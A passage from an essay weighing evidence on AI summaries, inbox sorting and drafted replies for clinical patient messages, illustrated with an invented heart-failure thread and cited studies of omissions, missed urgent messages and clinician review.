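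> Woman, 78, home after admission for heart failure. Weight up 3 kg. Takes furosemide 40 mg daily. Breathless at night due to anxiety. Review booked for next week.

It reads well, and it has five faults.

| In the summary | In the messages | What the prescriber loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about potassium | The nurse wrote that the result was pending (message 9) | A reason to wait before raising the dose again |
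| "Breathless at night due to anxiety" | The patient thinks it is nerves (11) | A common sign of worsening heart failure |
| "Weight up 3 kg", with no source | The daughter reported it (4) | Whom to ask about it, and the fact that no professional weighed the patient |
| Nothing about the scales | The daughter used "our old scales" (4) | The doubt about the number |
| "Furosemide 40 mg daily" | The clinic doubled the dose (7) and the daughter confirmed it (8) | The dose the patient actually takes |

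An outdated dose may be the most harmful error in a summary. If a prescriber believes a patient takes 40 mg when she already takes 80 mg, and decides to double the dose, the new order will be for 80 mg. Her dose will stay the same, but the clinic will believe it has increased.

Only one of the five faults is clearly a hallucination. The summary states that anxiety causes the breathlessness, but the thread shows only that the patient suspects it. The missing result, scales and attribution are omissions. The dose is harder to classify because it probably has a source. The medication list in the record may still show what the patient was taking when she left hospital, and the tool may have used that list instead of the newer message. Someone who checked the summary only for unsupported statements could miss four of the five faults.

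Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, warn that an AI tool could rewrite "I think this is anxiety" as "Symptoms caused by anxiety", or credit the patient with something a caregiver noticed. They don't measure how often such errors happen, but there is some evidence that users encounter them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) groups feedback from clinicians who use note-writing tools. The feedback includes repeated complaints that the tools confuse the patient's history with the caregiver's, attribute symptoms to the wrong person, and leave out detail on how to step a medicine's dose up or down. A language model wrote the descriptions of these groups, so they show that the complaints recur but not how common the errors are.

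A better summary needs only about a dozen more words:

> The patient is home after a heart failure admission. Their daughter reports a 3 kg gain on day 2, measured on old home scales, and no weight has been reported since. Furosemide was doubled to 80 mg on day 3, and a potassium result is pending. The patient was breathless at night on day 5 and thinks it is nerves.

The words "no weight since" are the hardest part of the summary to produce. The clinic had asked for a weight every morning, but the thread contains none after the second day, so nobody can tell whether the larger dose is working. A clinician notices the gap because she expected daily weights, but a tool that picks out the most important sentences misses it because no message mentions it.

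### What doctors find missing

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested the kind of summary that hospitals now get with their record software. Ten physicians in San Diego, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried Epic's tool on recent patients' records before the hospital introduced it. They commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments. The physicians made 71 favourable comments. They mentioned missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times, and hallucinated or otherwise wrong information 5 times.

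The tool ran on OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and output together. One physician complained that a summary covered just two notes. Current models accept far more text, which should fix the problems behind the 27 comments about technical limits. It would not necessarily fix those behind the 46 comments about missing information, which the reviewers counted separately, because the physicians often found that the missing fact was in a note the tool had summarised. One summary, for example, left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

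Some of the 46 may be matters of preference. The tool used the same prompt for everyone, and Kahl and colleagues point out that emergency and primary care doctors look for different things in a record. One physician who was interested in a colonoscopy got a problem list that included bunions and chickenpox. The true number may also be higher, because the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

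The most worrying of the five wrong statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the physician's comment, the stenosis was "severe" in the cardiology note but "moderate" in the summary. (The article's discussion can be read as describing the reverse.) Doctors often consider replacing the valve if the narrowing is severe and causes symptoms, but are more likely to just monitor it if it is moderate. Someone reading only the summary would have no reason to suspect the error.

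Earlier research also found more omissions than hallucinations, though by a narrower margin. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Williams and colleagues of 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency department visits. Of these summaries, 47% omitted something clinically relevant and 42% contained a hallucination. GPT-4 is an older model, so these figures may not reflect how current models perform. Kahl and colleagues cite another study, of 450 clinical notes, that found much lower rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations.

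The two sets of figures may look incompatible because they count different things. Suppose 3.45% is the chance that a summary omits any one important statement. A summary of a record with 20 important statements would then omit at least one about half the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise the low rate even if half of its summaries left out something important.

Newer models still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, summarise 25 hospital stays, and used software to flag ten possible omissions in each summary. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the 250 candidates. At least one of them judged 141 to be clinically meaningful omissions, or 5.64 per summary, and both agreed on 71. All but one of the summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed. The clinicians may have been too ready to confirm omissions, because each candidate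 came with a short explanation written by a language model and the test included no decoys. Even so, they agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed, so part of what gets counted as error in a summary is disagreement between clinicians about what matters.

### How clinicians' own summaries compare

An error rate for AI summaries means little unless we know how well a person would have done. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for general practice in England. Seven doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, each with ten consultations spread over at least two years. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors then rated both summaries against the full record.

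The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher than GPT-4's, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Contrary to what the omission studies would suggest, the raters found GPT-4 less likely than the doctors to leave out important information. Its weakness was superfluous detail. Raters agreed that the doctors' summaries were free of it in 91.9% of ratings, compared with only 40.5% for GPT-4's. Accuracy was about equal, with 12 inaccuracies identified in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's.

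Several features of the study limit what this result shows. The raters correctly guessed who had written a summary in 89.8% of cases, so the ratings were not effectively blind. All seven doctors were co-authors. The ten tidy consultations were also much easier to summarise than a hospital stay or a real record with years of copied text. A model can include nearly everything important when there is little to include, which probably explains some of the difference from the San Diego results.

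The one error that a rater labelled as a hallucination closely resembles the invented thread. GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The blood test that would have shown how well the diabetes was controlled had not been done yet. GPT-4 had replaced the real reason with a likely one, which implied a test result that didn't exist.

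The doctors took a median of just over 7 minutes to read each record before they began writing, in a system where a standard appointment lasts 10 minutes. GPT-4 took 16 seconds to produce a summary. Clinicians without a summary often skim the record or read only the last entry, so for a busy clinic it may be fair to compare the summaries with a hurried reading. Nobody in this study read in a hurry, so the results may understate how useful the summaries would be.

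### What happens to the patient's side of the story

Accuracy tests usually concentrate on diagnoses, drugs and results. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026) instead started by asking ten patients and eight clinicians in south-west England what a summary should contain about a person's life. The patients mentioned daily routines, who supports them, recent losses or strains, and how they want to be cared for. Clinicians then wrote reference summaries of recorded US consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the researchers compared these with summaries from language models.

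The 72 consultations touched on an average of 3.6 such topics each. The best model's summaries captured an average of 0.8, and 49% of them captured none. The model also sometimes invented procedures and medicines. Yet the raters considered its summaries nearly as complete and fluent as the clinicians' own, so a summary can pass an ordinary quality check while omitting most of these topics. The researchers tested only small open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because they could not send recordings of patients to an outside company. A large commercial model might do considerably better.

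The Dutch study suggests something similar. Van Linschoten and colleagues observed 535 consultations by 12 general practitioners, before and after they began using the note-writing tool. With the tool, the notes contained about 20% fewer symptoms, which patients report, but 12% more signs, which clinicians observe, and 18% more elements of the treatment plan. Each observation period lasted only two days, so the pattern needs confirming.

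In the invented thread, the patient believes her breathlessness is nerves, so she may not call for help if it gets worse. A summary that omits her explanation as medically worthless loses that warning. Presenting her explanation as the diagnosis is a worse error, because her belief isn't evidence about her heart.

### Few studies of message threads

None of the evidence discussed so far comes from summaries of clinical message threads, and very little such evidence exists. Research on AI and patient messages has mostly concerned drafted replies, the subject of *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) began with 246,588 message threads from Stanford, which would be very well suited to a study of summaries. But its purpose was to find errors in drafts, so the researchers reduced the threads to single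 exchanges, each with one patient message, one draft and one reply. This removed the series of exchanges that makes a thread hard to summarise. *Summarizing Online Patient Conversations Using Generative Language Models* (Nair, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) did study conversations between people, but they were patients on public forums, with no care team involved.

Findings about charts and consultations may not apply to message threads. A thread is much shorter than a chart, so a current model can read all of it, and length should cause fewer omissions. But threads are harder to summarize in other ways. Later messages overrule earlier ones, as when the clinic doubles the dose. Some messages make no sense on their own, such as the daughter's confirmation that her mother has started "the new dose", which can't be understood without message 7. Threads also have several writers, and the Dutch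 doctors found that their tool's summaries tended to be worse when more people took part, and for follow-up consultations and telephone calls. The heart failure thread has five parties and is all follow-up. If anything, the published error rates probably understate how often a summary of a thread would confuse who said what, and overstate how much a current model would miss because of length.

### Whether a summary changes the reader's decision

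A faulty summary harms nobody if the clinician would have made the same decision anyway. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a summary changes the decision. GPT-4 simulated a conversation between a doctor and a patient from each of 100 written case descriptions, then rewrote the patient's answers as a summary, with instructions not to change the content. Readers saw each case in only one of its three forms and answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

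Readers of the conversations and summaries recommended more care at home and fewer resources than readers of the original descriptions. Readers agreed with one another least on the summaries. Four language models that answered the same questions didn't shift in this way.

The readers were 36 medical students, though the paper calls them clinicians, and experienced doctors might be less easily swayed. It is also unclear whether the wording caused the shift, because the simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so some facts may have been missing before GPT-4 wrote the summary. The distinction hardly matters for a clinic, since real summaries both reword and leave things out. The direction of the shift is troubling because a clinic shouldn't lean towards care at home for a patient with heart failure who has become breathless at night.

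*Warning people about the risk of AI error* recounts older evidence that people repeatedly judge the same option differently when its description changes, including in medical decisions. Psychologists call this a framing effect. "Gained 3 kg in two days" and "3 kg heavier on home scales than in hospital" could both describe message 4, but they don't sound equally urgent.

A summary can also change how a clinician reads everything else. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, gave 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation a year of invented data on exercise, sleep and blood pressure, sometimes with an AI summary. Many read the summary first and then went to the charts to confirm it, and one said "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". The participants thought this saved time, but their workload ratings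 did not differ significantly with and without the summaries.

Reading to confirm a summary is a reasonable way to check whether its statements are true but a poor way to find omissions, because the reader looks for what the summary mentions. The summaries in that study were mostly accurate, so the study can't show what the professionals would have done with a bad one.

### The London screening letter

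In 2025, a false summary reached a patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy man in his twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse asked about the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together.

They found a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that his general practice used to process incoming documents. The entry dated from about the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness, which he had not had, and attributed them to probable angina due to coronary artery disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's address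 as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

Nolan reviewed the records, and Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, confirmed the mistake and called it a one-off human error. The person at the practice who reviewed the summary had noticed the problem and begun correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not answer her questions, so the cause remains unknown. The address reads like placeholder text, so one guess is that the tool had no usable document to work from and produced a typical hospital letter instead.

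This single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show what can follow when staff save a summary to the record. The screening invitation presumably came from the false diagnosis, and whoever sent it had no reason to check the summary against the hospital letter. The man wasn't physically harmed because he was well enough informed to know he wasn't diabetic and happened to see a nurse the next day. The angina might have been harder to disprove, particularly for an older patient who wasn't sure what the hospital had told them.

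The tool was in the UK's lowest risk class for medical devices, and Anima Health is seeking a higher one. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics and general practitioner whom Nolan interviewed, argues that software takes on a medical purpose when it changes the original text rather than just recording it. The flawed summary of the heart failure thread supports his argument, because four of its five faults came from cutting and rewording the text and did not involve advice.

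### What a summary is good enough for

The evidence reasonably supports using summaries for preparation. A doctor who reads one before seeing a patient can ask about anything that looks odd, and the simulated records suggest that she would be about as well informed as if a colleague had written it. Kahl and colleagues similarly recommend treating a summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the chart. Extracting named facts is also fairly safe, provided the tool keeps the date and speaker with each fact, because checking one takes seconds.

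The support is much weaker for using a summary as the only basis for changing a dose. The studies have found errors in the details that such decisions depend on, including the severity of a condition and the reason for an earlier change. They also don't support relying on a summary to record who reported what, or to state the cause of a symptom that no clinician has assessed. No study described here compares the decisions clinicians make from a summary of a thread with those they make from the thread itself, which would test the premise most directly.

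Summaries omit facts more often than they state false ones, so what a summary includes deserves more trust than what its omissions seem to imply. If a summary mentions that the patient is breathless at night, the prescriber has good reason to open the original message, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the patient is breathing normally. Much of the time that summaries are supposed to save comes from assuming that unmentioned symptoms are absent.

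The premise therefore holds for some uses but not in general. A summary is a sound enough basis for rebooking the review, and usually for deciding which patient to ring first thing. For the diuretic, it is sound enough only if the prescriber also reads messages 4, 7, 9 and 11, and then her decision rests on the messages. Relying on the clinician's review to make up the difference means relying on it most where it is weakest, in catching omissions. A prescriber can check the statement that anxiety causes the breathlessness by opening one message, which the summary could link to, but nothing in the summary would lead her to the pending potassium result.

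## Sorting messages and drafting replies

A faulty summary can mislead only someone who has opened the thread, whereas a sorting tool influences who opens a message and when. A drafting tool proposes a reply once a clinician has opened the message. Clinics tend to describe both sorting and drafting tools as support, but sorting mistakes get much less scrutiny than drafting mistakes.

### How a tool sorts an inbox

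Normally somebody has to read a message to know how urgent it is. Apathy, Hicks and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* that when a team shares an inbox, one of its members still has to do this reading.

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses software to help sort patient messages. In Northern California, triage nurses and physicians helped label about 20,000 messages by topic, such as medication requests or respiratory symptoms, and marked the more urgent ones. According to Kaiser Permanente, programmers trained language-processing software on these examples and connected it to the health record in May 2022. The software labels each new message, and the labels determine who receives it and whether it is expedited to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that a regional team, including medical assistants, pharmacists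 and other doctors, resolved 31.9% of 4.7 million messages before they reached an individual physician's inbox.

A label's urgency rating therefore determines how long a patient waits, and its topic determines who reads her message first and what that reader knows. A medical assistant who books appointments would probably notice less in message 11 of the invented thread than the heart failure nurse would.

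### Message 11 in the wrong queue

Suppose a sorting tool reads message 11 without the rest of the thread. In this message, the patient attributes her breathlessness at night to nerves. The tool labels it "routine" and places it in a queue that the practice clears within three working days, although it needs attention the same day. A clinician would probably notice the mistake on opening the message, but the label delays that review, and nobody approves the label in the meantime.

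Suppose the tool sorts the message correctly but drafts a bad reply that suggests breathing exercises and says that anxiety often disturbs sleep. The patient receives nothing until a clinician opens the draft and sends it, so the clinician has a chance to catch the fault. She may still miss it, as most physicians missed each planted error in a simulation that Medical Economics describes.

Replies can take a long time even without a sorting mistake. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* found that patients who preferred English waited a median of 4.0 hours for a first reply from anyone on the care team, but a quarter of those replies took more than 20 hours. Of their threads, 68.4% received a reply within one business day. For patients who preferred Spanish, the median wait was 8.4 hours, and 58.0% of threads received a reply within one business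 day.

Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, warn that a tool could keep a low-ranked message at the bottom of the inbox. They suggest that a real system should also account for how long each message has waited, since some health systems require an answer within 72 hours regardless of urgency. Accounting for waiting time would limit the damage from a wrong label, but 72 hours is far too long for message 11.

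### Counting missed urgent messages separately

A sorting tool can miss an urgent message by treating it as routine, or raise a false alarm by treating a routine message as urgent. A false alarm takes up some of a clinician's time, while a miss can delay a patient's treatment. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, and because urgent messages are rare, it can be very high even if the tool misses nearly all of them.

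Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, counted them separately. They took 2,000 text messages from patients in three states who were covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing any AI output, and 165 messages turned out to contain a hazard. The researchers then tested thirteen configurations of AI and simpler software. These are four of them:

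| Tool | Hazards found (of 165) | Hazards missed | False alarms (of 1,835) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 112 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 116 | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 162 | 10 |
| Logistic regression | 160 | 5 | 1,665 |

Gemini classified 91.4% of the messages correctly but missed almost every hazard. A program that labeled every message routine would have scored slightly higher, at 91.8%. By contrast, the logistic regression, a simple statistical model based on the words in a message, flagged more than nine messages in ten.

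The language models' poor results are surprising because their instructions were to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. GPT-5.5 and Claude both missed more hazards when they were also given eight similar messages with the physicians' labels. Newer models may do better, but the ones tested were not old or small.

No tool met the benchmark the researchers had set for sorting without a physician, which was to identify at least 80% of hazards and at least 80% of harmless messages. Two arrangements caught more than 80% of hazards by sending flagged messages to clinicians for review. The safer one flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages and missed 5 hazards. The other flagged 729 and missed 12. Clinicians using the safer arrangement would still have to read about seven in every eight messages.

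The test was hard because the researchers excluded purely administrative messages, which are easy to recognise, and gave each tool a single message without the rest of the conversation. The patients also averaged about four emergency department visits a year, so they were not typical even of Medicaid patients. But their messages were more colloquial than the scripted cases researchers often use, and real inboxes contain many such messages. In message 11, for example, "nerves" is an everyday word for a symptom that looks serious only to someone who knows about the heart failure.

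### Other results on urgency

Kaiser's Southern California medical group has the most encouraging results from daily use. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports on more than 3 million messages that the group's tool sorted. The tool was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for patients' own reports of urgency. The time to answer high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5, though average waits are not comparable between health systems. The developers configured the tool to accept more false alarms for serious symptoms, such as shortness of breath.

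Some of the improvement probably came from a central hub that the group also set up, where clinicians answer messages. The article doesn't report how many urgent messages the tool missed, and the 5-hour figure excludes them if it covers only messages the tool marked as high-acuity.

Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, report a much higher accuracy of 97.5% for a version of GPT-4o that they trained further on a hospital's messages. They had only 280 messages, all from one health system in Illinois. That accuracy means about seven errors, and they do not specify how many were urgent messages marked as routine. They do warn that accuracy can mislead when one class of message dominates.

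Gatto and colleagues avoided fixed labels because clinicians disagree about what "urgent" means. Their models compare two messages at a time and choose the one a clinician should see first. After comparing every pair, the software ranks the inbox by how often each message was chosen. On 566 pairs of real messages, the best model chose correctly 77% of the time. It was right on 92% of the easiest pairs, in which the messages were at least four levels apart on the researchers' six-level scale, such as an emergency and a problem the patient could manage at home.

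These models also received each patient's diagnoses and medicines, which would help with message 11 because the record would show heart failure. The scores call for caution because a language model inferred the correct answers from clinicians' replies, and because privacy rules limited the test on real messages to models that ran on the hospital's own secure computer.

A study of a different kind of tool suggests why message 11 might be hard. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that advises the public, on invented cases. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that in more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In borderline cases, it also tended to recommend less urgent care when family or friends played down the symptoms, as the patient herself does in the thread.

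### How the Dartmouth researchers scored drafts

Drafting tools have the advantage that a clinician can compare a draft with what she would have written. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) quantified this comparison in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* The team, mostly from Dartmouth College, presented the study that July.

They collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians, each consisting of a patient's message and the reply. News coverage gave these figures prominence, but about 144,000 of the conversations served as training data. The researchers scored drafts on three much smaller sets:

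- 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians had actually sent.
- 300 real messages with new replies by paid clinicians, who had no inbox to clear.
- 100 partly invented messages, also with new replies by paid clinicians.

Six models wrote drafts. Three were small models that a hospital can run itself (Llama, Aloe and Qwen), and three were larger (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS). To protect patients' privacy, the researchers tested the larger models only on the 100 partly invented messages.

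The scoring software searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. The clinician would have to add any sentence without a match and delete anything left over in the draft. Suppose a clinician's reply to message 11 has four sentences. Two ask whether the breathlessness is worse lying flat and what the patient weighed that morning, one promises a call from the nurse, and one explains when to ring for an ambulance. An eight-sentence draft contains only the last two points, so the clinician would have to add both questions.

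- Recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, is 2/4 = 0.50.
- Precision, the share of the draft that she would keep, is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The overall score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.33.

The researchers interpret the score as the proportion of editing that the draft saves, assuming that adding and deleting take equal effort. The best larger model, Gemini with a prompt describing what good replies contain, scored 0.26. A small Qwen model that the team had trained further scored 0.25. For comparison, they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, and it scored 0.24.

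Clinicians answer the same message so differently that even a good draft may score badly. A low score therefore doesn't show that a draft is wrong or unsafe, but it does suggest that a tool aimed at clinicians in general can save each of them only a limited amount of editing.

### What the drafts lacked

The content of the drafts is more revealing than the overall scores. The researchers used software to estimate how many replies contained each kind of content. These figures compare clinicians with the three small models before any adaptation:

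| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The models gave explanations and plans where clinicians often asked for more information first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The model drafted a reply suggesting that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that editing the draft's wording would not have produced.

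Developers can correct some of this. A prompt that described the expected kinds of content raised the share of drafts with symptom questions from 2% to 26%, and the team's training method raised it to 29%. Measuring whether those were the right questions is harder. Each question adds another message and may delay treatment, so a clinician who already has enough information should not ask one.

Lee's coding of 201 drafts from the Ohio pilot found a similar division between manner and substance. Two physicians judged each draft against a standard framework for medical communication and found only strengths in 26.4% of drafts, only limitations in 27.4%, and both in 46.3%. Strengths outnumbered limitations in building rapport and setting out next steps, but limitations were more common in giving information and asking questions. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information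 about donating blood.

The tool in that pilot used GPT-3.5 and had access to little of the record, so a current tool might avoid many of the errors. The reviewers' willingness to use the drafts is a more lasting concern. On average, they would have used at least part of 56.5% of the drafts for general messages, even though nearly three-quarters of all the drafts had some limitation, so, as Lee notes, frequent use of drafts is poor evidence of their quality.

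### Whether drafts save time

An early pilot at Stanford, published in 2024, gave draft replies to 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians. Physician's Weekly reports that the clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and that the time they spent reading, writing and acting on messages did not change. They still found the tool easy to use and good for their well-being. Starting from a draft may feel easier than writing from scratch, even if it takes just as long.

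In Lee's pilot, however, two of the six physicians left early for lack of enthusiasm, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They felt that reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental effort, and that the record's existing shortcuts could do much the same job.

Later findings on time are mixed but mostly disappointing. Seegmiller and colleagues cite several evaluations in which drafting saved clinicians very little time, including *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). TechTarget mentions early research in which drafts cut response times by up to 7%, but doesn't identify it. Faster responses may also shorten patients' waits without reducing clinicians' work.

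Editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply because the clinician first has to read the draft, compare it with the patient's message and the record, and decide what to keep. Longer drafts add to this work. Tim Burdick, the family doctor on the Dartmouth team, estimates that a clinician who must change 75% of a draft may do better to start from scratch, and that the real benefit begins when she edits less than 30%. The best models in his team's study would have left about three-quarters of the editing still to do. The measures aren't identical, but his suggestion that better drafts could save an hour or two a day looks optimistic by comparison.

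The study used software to estimate what clinicians would change and did not time any edits. The hospital was not using these models on live messages. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) notes that the data came from a single rural health system and that the announcement reported no patient outcomes. The study gives good reason to expect that editing will sometimes take longer than writing, but it doesn't establish how often.

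### What patients think, and what California requires

Praise for the tone of AI drafts often comes from clinicians. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, 49 clinicians rated replies by GPT-3.5 and by doctors without being told which were which. They rated the AI replies higher for empathy and readability, and found no significant difference in relevance or accuracy. Patients might judge the same replies differently, especially if they knew which ones AI had written.

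A 2025 survey by Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University asked patients about invented messages and replies. The patients slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies, but they were somewhat less satisfied when told that AI had been involved. Most were satisfied either way. The differences were small, and none of the patients was waiting for an answer about their own health. Still, the result is awkward for clinics, because being honest about using AI makes patients like the message a little less.

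Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required a notice on messages about a patient's clinical information that health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices produce with generative AI. The notice must include a statement that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters. It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed", which covers drafts that clinicians check before sending.

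The law doesn't define this review. It requires both reading and reviewing, so a glance before pressing send presumably isn't enough. But it sets no minimum time and doesn't expressly require the reviewer to open the record or change anything.

The purpose of the notice suggests a more demanding standard. A patient who reads that AI generated a message learns that a clinician may not have vouched for it. Waiving the notice makes sense only if a clinician has vouched for the message, meaning she would have been willing to write it herself. To know that, she has to read the patient's message, check the facts in the draft against the record, and consider what the draft should have asked. Before approving the breathing exercises drafted in reply to message 11, she would need to know about the weight gain, the doubled diuretic and the pending potassium result, which she couldn't learn by proofreading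 the draft.

Such a review takes most of the time that writing a reply would, so although the waiver rewards clinics for having a clinician check each draft, it may also tempt them to make the check as quick as possible. Even under a strict reading, the law would not cover sorting, because it applies only to messages to patients, and a label is not one. The patient in the thread would have no right under this law to learn that software had put her message in the routine queue.

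### Whether labels and drafts are a sound enough basis

AI drafts are a sound enough basis for some parts of a reply. They are usually courteous and often adequate for explaining common next steps, such as how to book a blood test. They are much less dependable in assessing a symptom, because the models tend to offer an explanation when the clinician needs another fact. A draft can help a clinician word what she has already decided to tell the patient, but it is a poor basis for making that decision.

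An "urgent" label from the tool is a good enough reason to open a message sooner, even if the label is often wrong, because the clinician will discover any error on reading the message. But a "routine" label is not a sound basis for letting a clinical message wait. GPT-5.5 missed about two-thirds of the hazards in the Medicaid messages, and Kaiser's results, though better, don't include a published count of misses.

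With a fixed number of staff, moving some messages up the inbox moves others down, so even a tool used only to move messages up can leave some patients waiting longer than if messages were read in order of arrival. If a clinic had first read the Medicaid messages that GPT-5.5 flagged, it would have read the 252 false alarms before the 112 hazards that the model missed. Such a tool can still reduce harm overall if it brings forward enough urgent messages, and Kaiser's shorter waits suggest that this is possible.

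Careful review can fix a poor draft before the patient receives it, but a wrong "routine" label delays the review itself. Even if the clinician reads message 11 carefully, the patient has already spent nights short of breath waiting for her to open it.

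## Whether clinicians catch the tool's errors

Once a clinician has opened a message, the patient depends on her to notice the tool's errors. The argument's third premise is that she can and does catch the ones that matter.

### What a clinician needs in order to check

To review a summary independently, the prescriber at the heart failure clinic needs access to its sources, time to read them and enough knowledge to see what is wrong. For the invented thread, the sources are the twelve messages, the medication list and the laboratory system, where she can check whether the potassium result has arrived since the nurse wrote that it was pending. Anyone who compares the summary with message 7 can see that "40 mg" is out of date, but it takes some knowledge of diuretics to see why a missing potassium result matters. She may lose that knowledge if she relies on such tools for years.

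A prescriber who has the access, time and competence to check a summary against the messages also needs a reason to do so. A fluent summary doesn't show which line is wrong. She will probably open the messages if a statement surprises her or if she knows the decision is risky. Otherwise, she needs a habit of opening them whatever the summary says.

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, add that a reviewer needs the authority to act on what a check reveals. A community nurse might notice that the summary gives the wrong dose but have no way to correct it or hold up the clinic's order. Atiku and colleagues call it "oversight asymmetry" when someone has a duty to verify an output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so. A check that is reasonable in one clinic can therefore be impossible in another. Atiku and colleagues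 developed the idea from 64 Reddit threads, only a few of which concerned AI documentation. The idea is useful for examining how a clinic has arranged its reviews, but it doesn't show how many clinics have arranged them badly.

### Why an omission is harder to catch than a false statement

A clinician can check a summary for false statements line by line. If it contains five statements, she makes five comparisons with the record, and she knows what to search for each time. To check for omissions, she has to read all twelve messages, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary, then decide which facts matter for this decision and look for each of them in the summary.

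A clinician who reads the whole thread may still miss what a draft reply leaves out. A reply to message 11 should probably ask whether the breathlessness is worse when the patient lies flat, but that question appears nowhere in the thread. The clinician has to think of it herself, and she has little reason to when the draft looks complete.

Kahl and colleagues, whose physicians reported many more omissions than hallucinations, also conclude that missing information is harder to detect. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, gives the same explanation, that the reader has to notice what is absent rather than correct what is present. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* adds that changes of emphasis may not be apparent from the text either.

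There is some evidence from real drafts that clinicians catch the tool's errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* used software to look for errors in drafts at Stanford. The software found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used, a 60% reduction from 0.69, so clinicians seem to reject many of the worst drafts. But subtle failures of clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used, such as failing to send the patient for urgent care, leaving out what to do if symptoms got worse, or overlooking other possible diagnoses. The evidence is not strong, because software counted the errors and the paper treats the lower rate in used drafts partly as a check that the software worked.

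### Twenty physicians and four flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues tested clinicians' review directly, in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics lists:

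- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated diabetic ketoacidosis in a child as a stomach bug. In this emergency, a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

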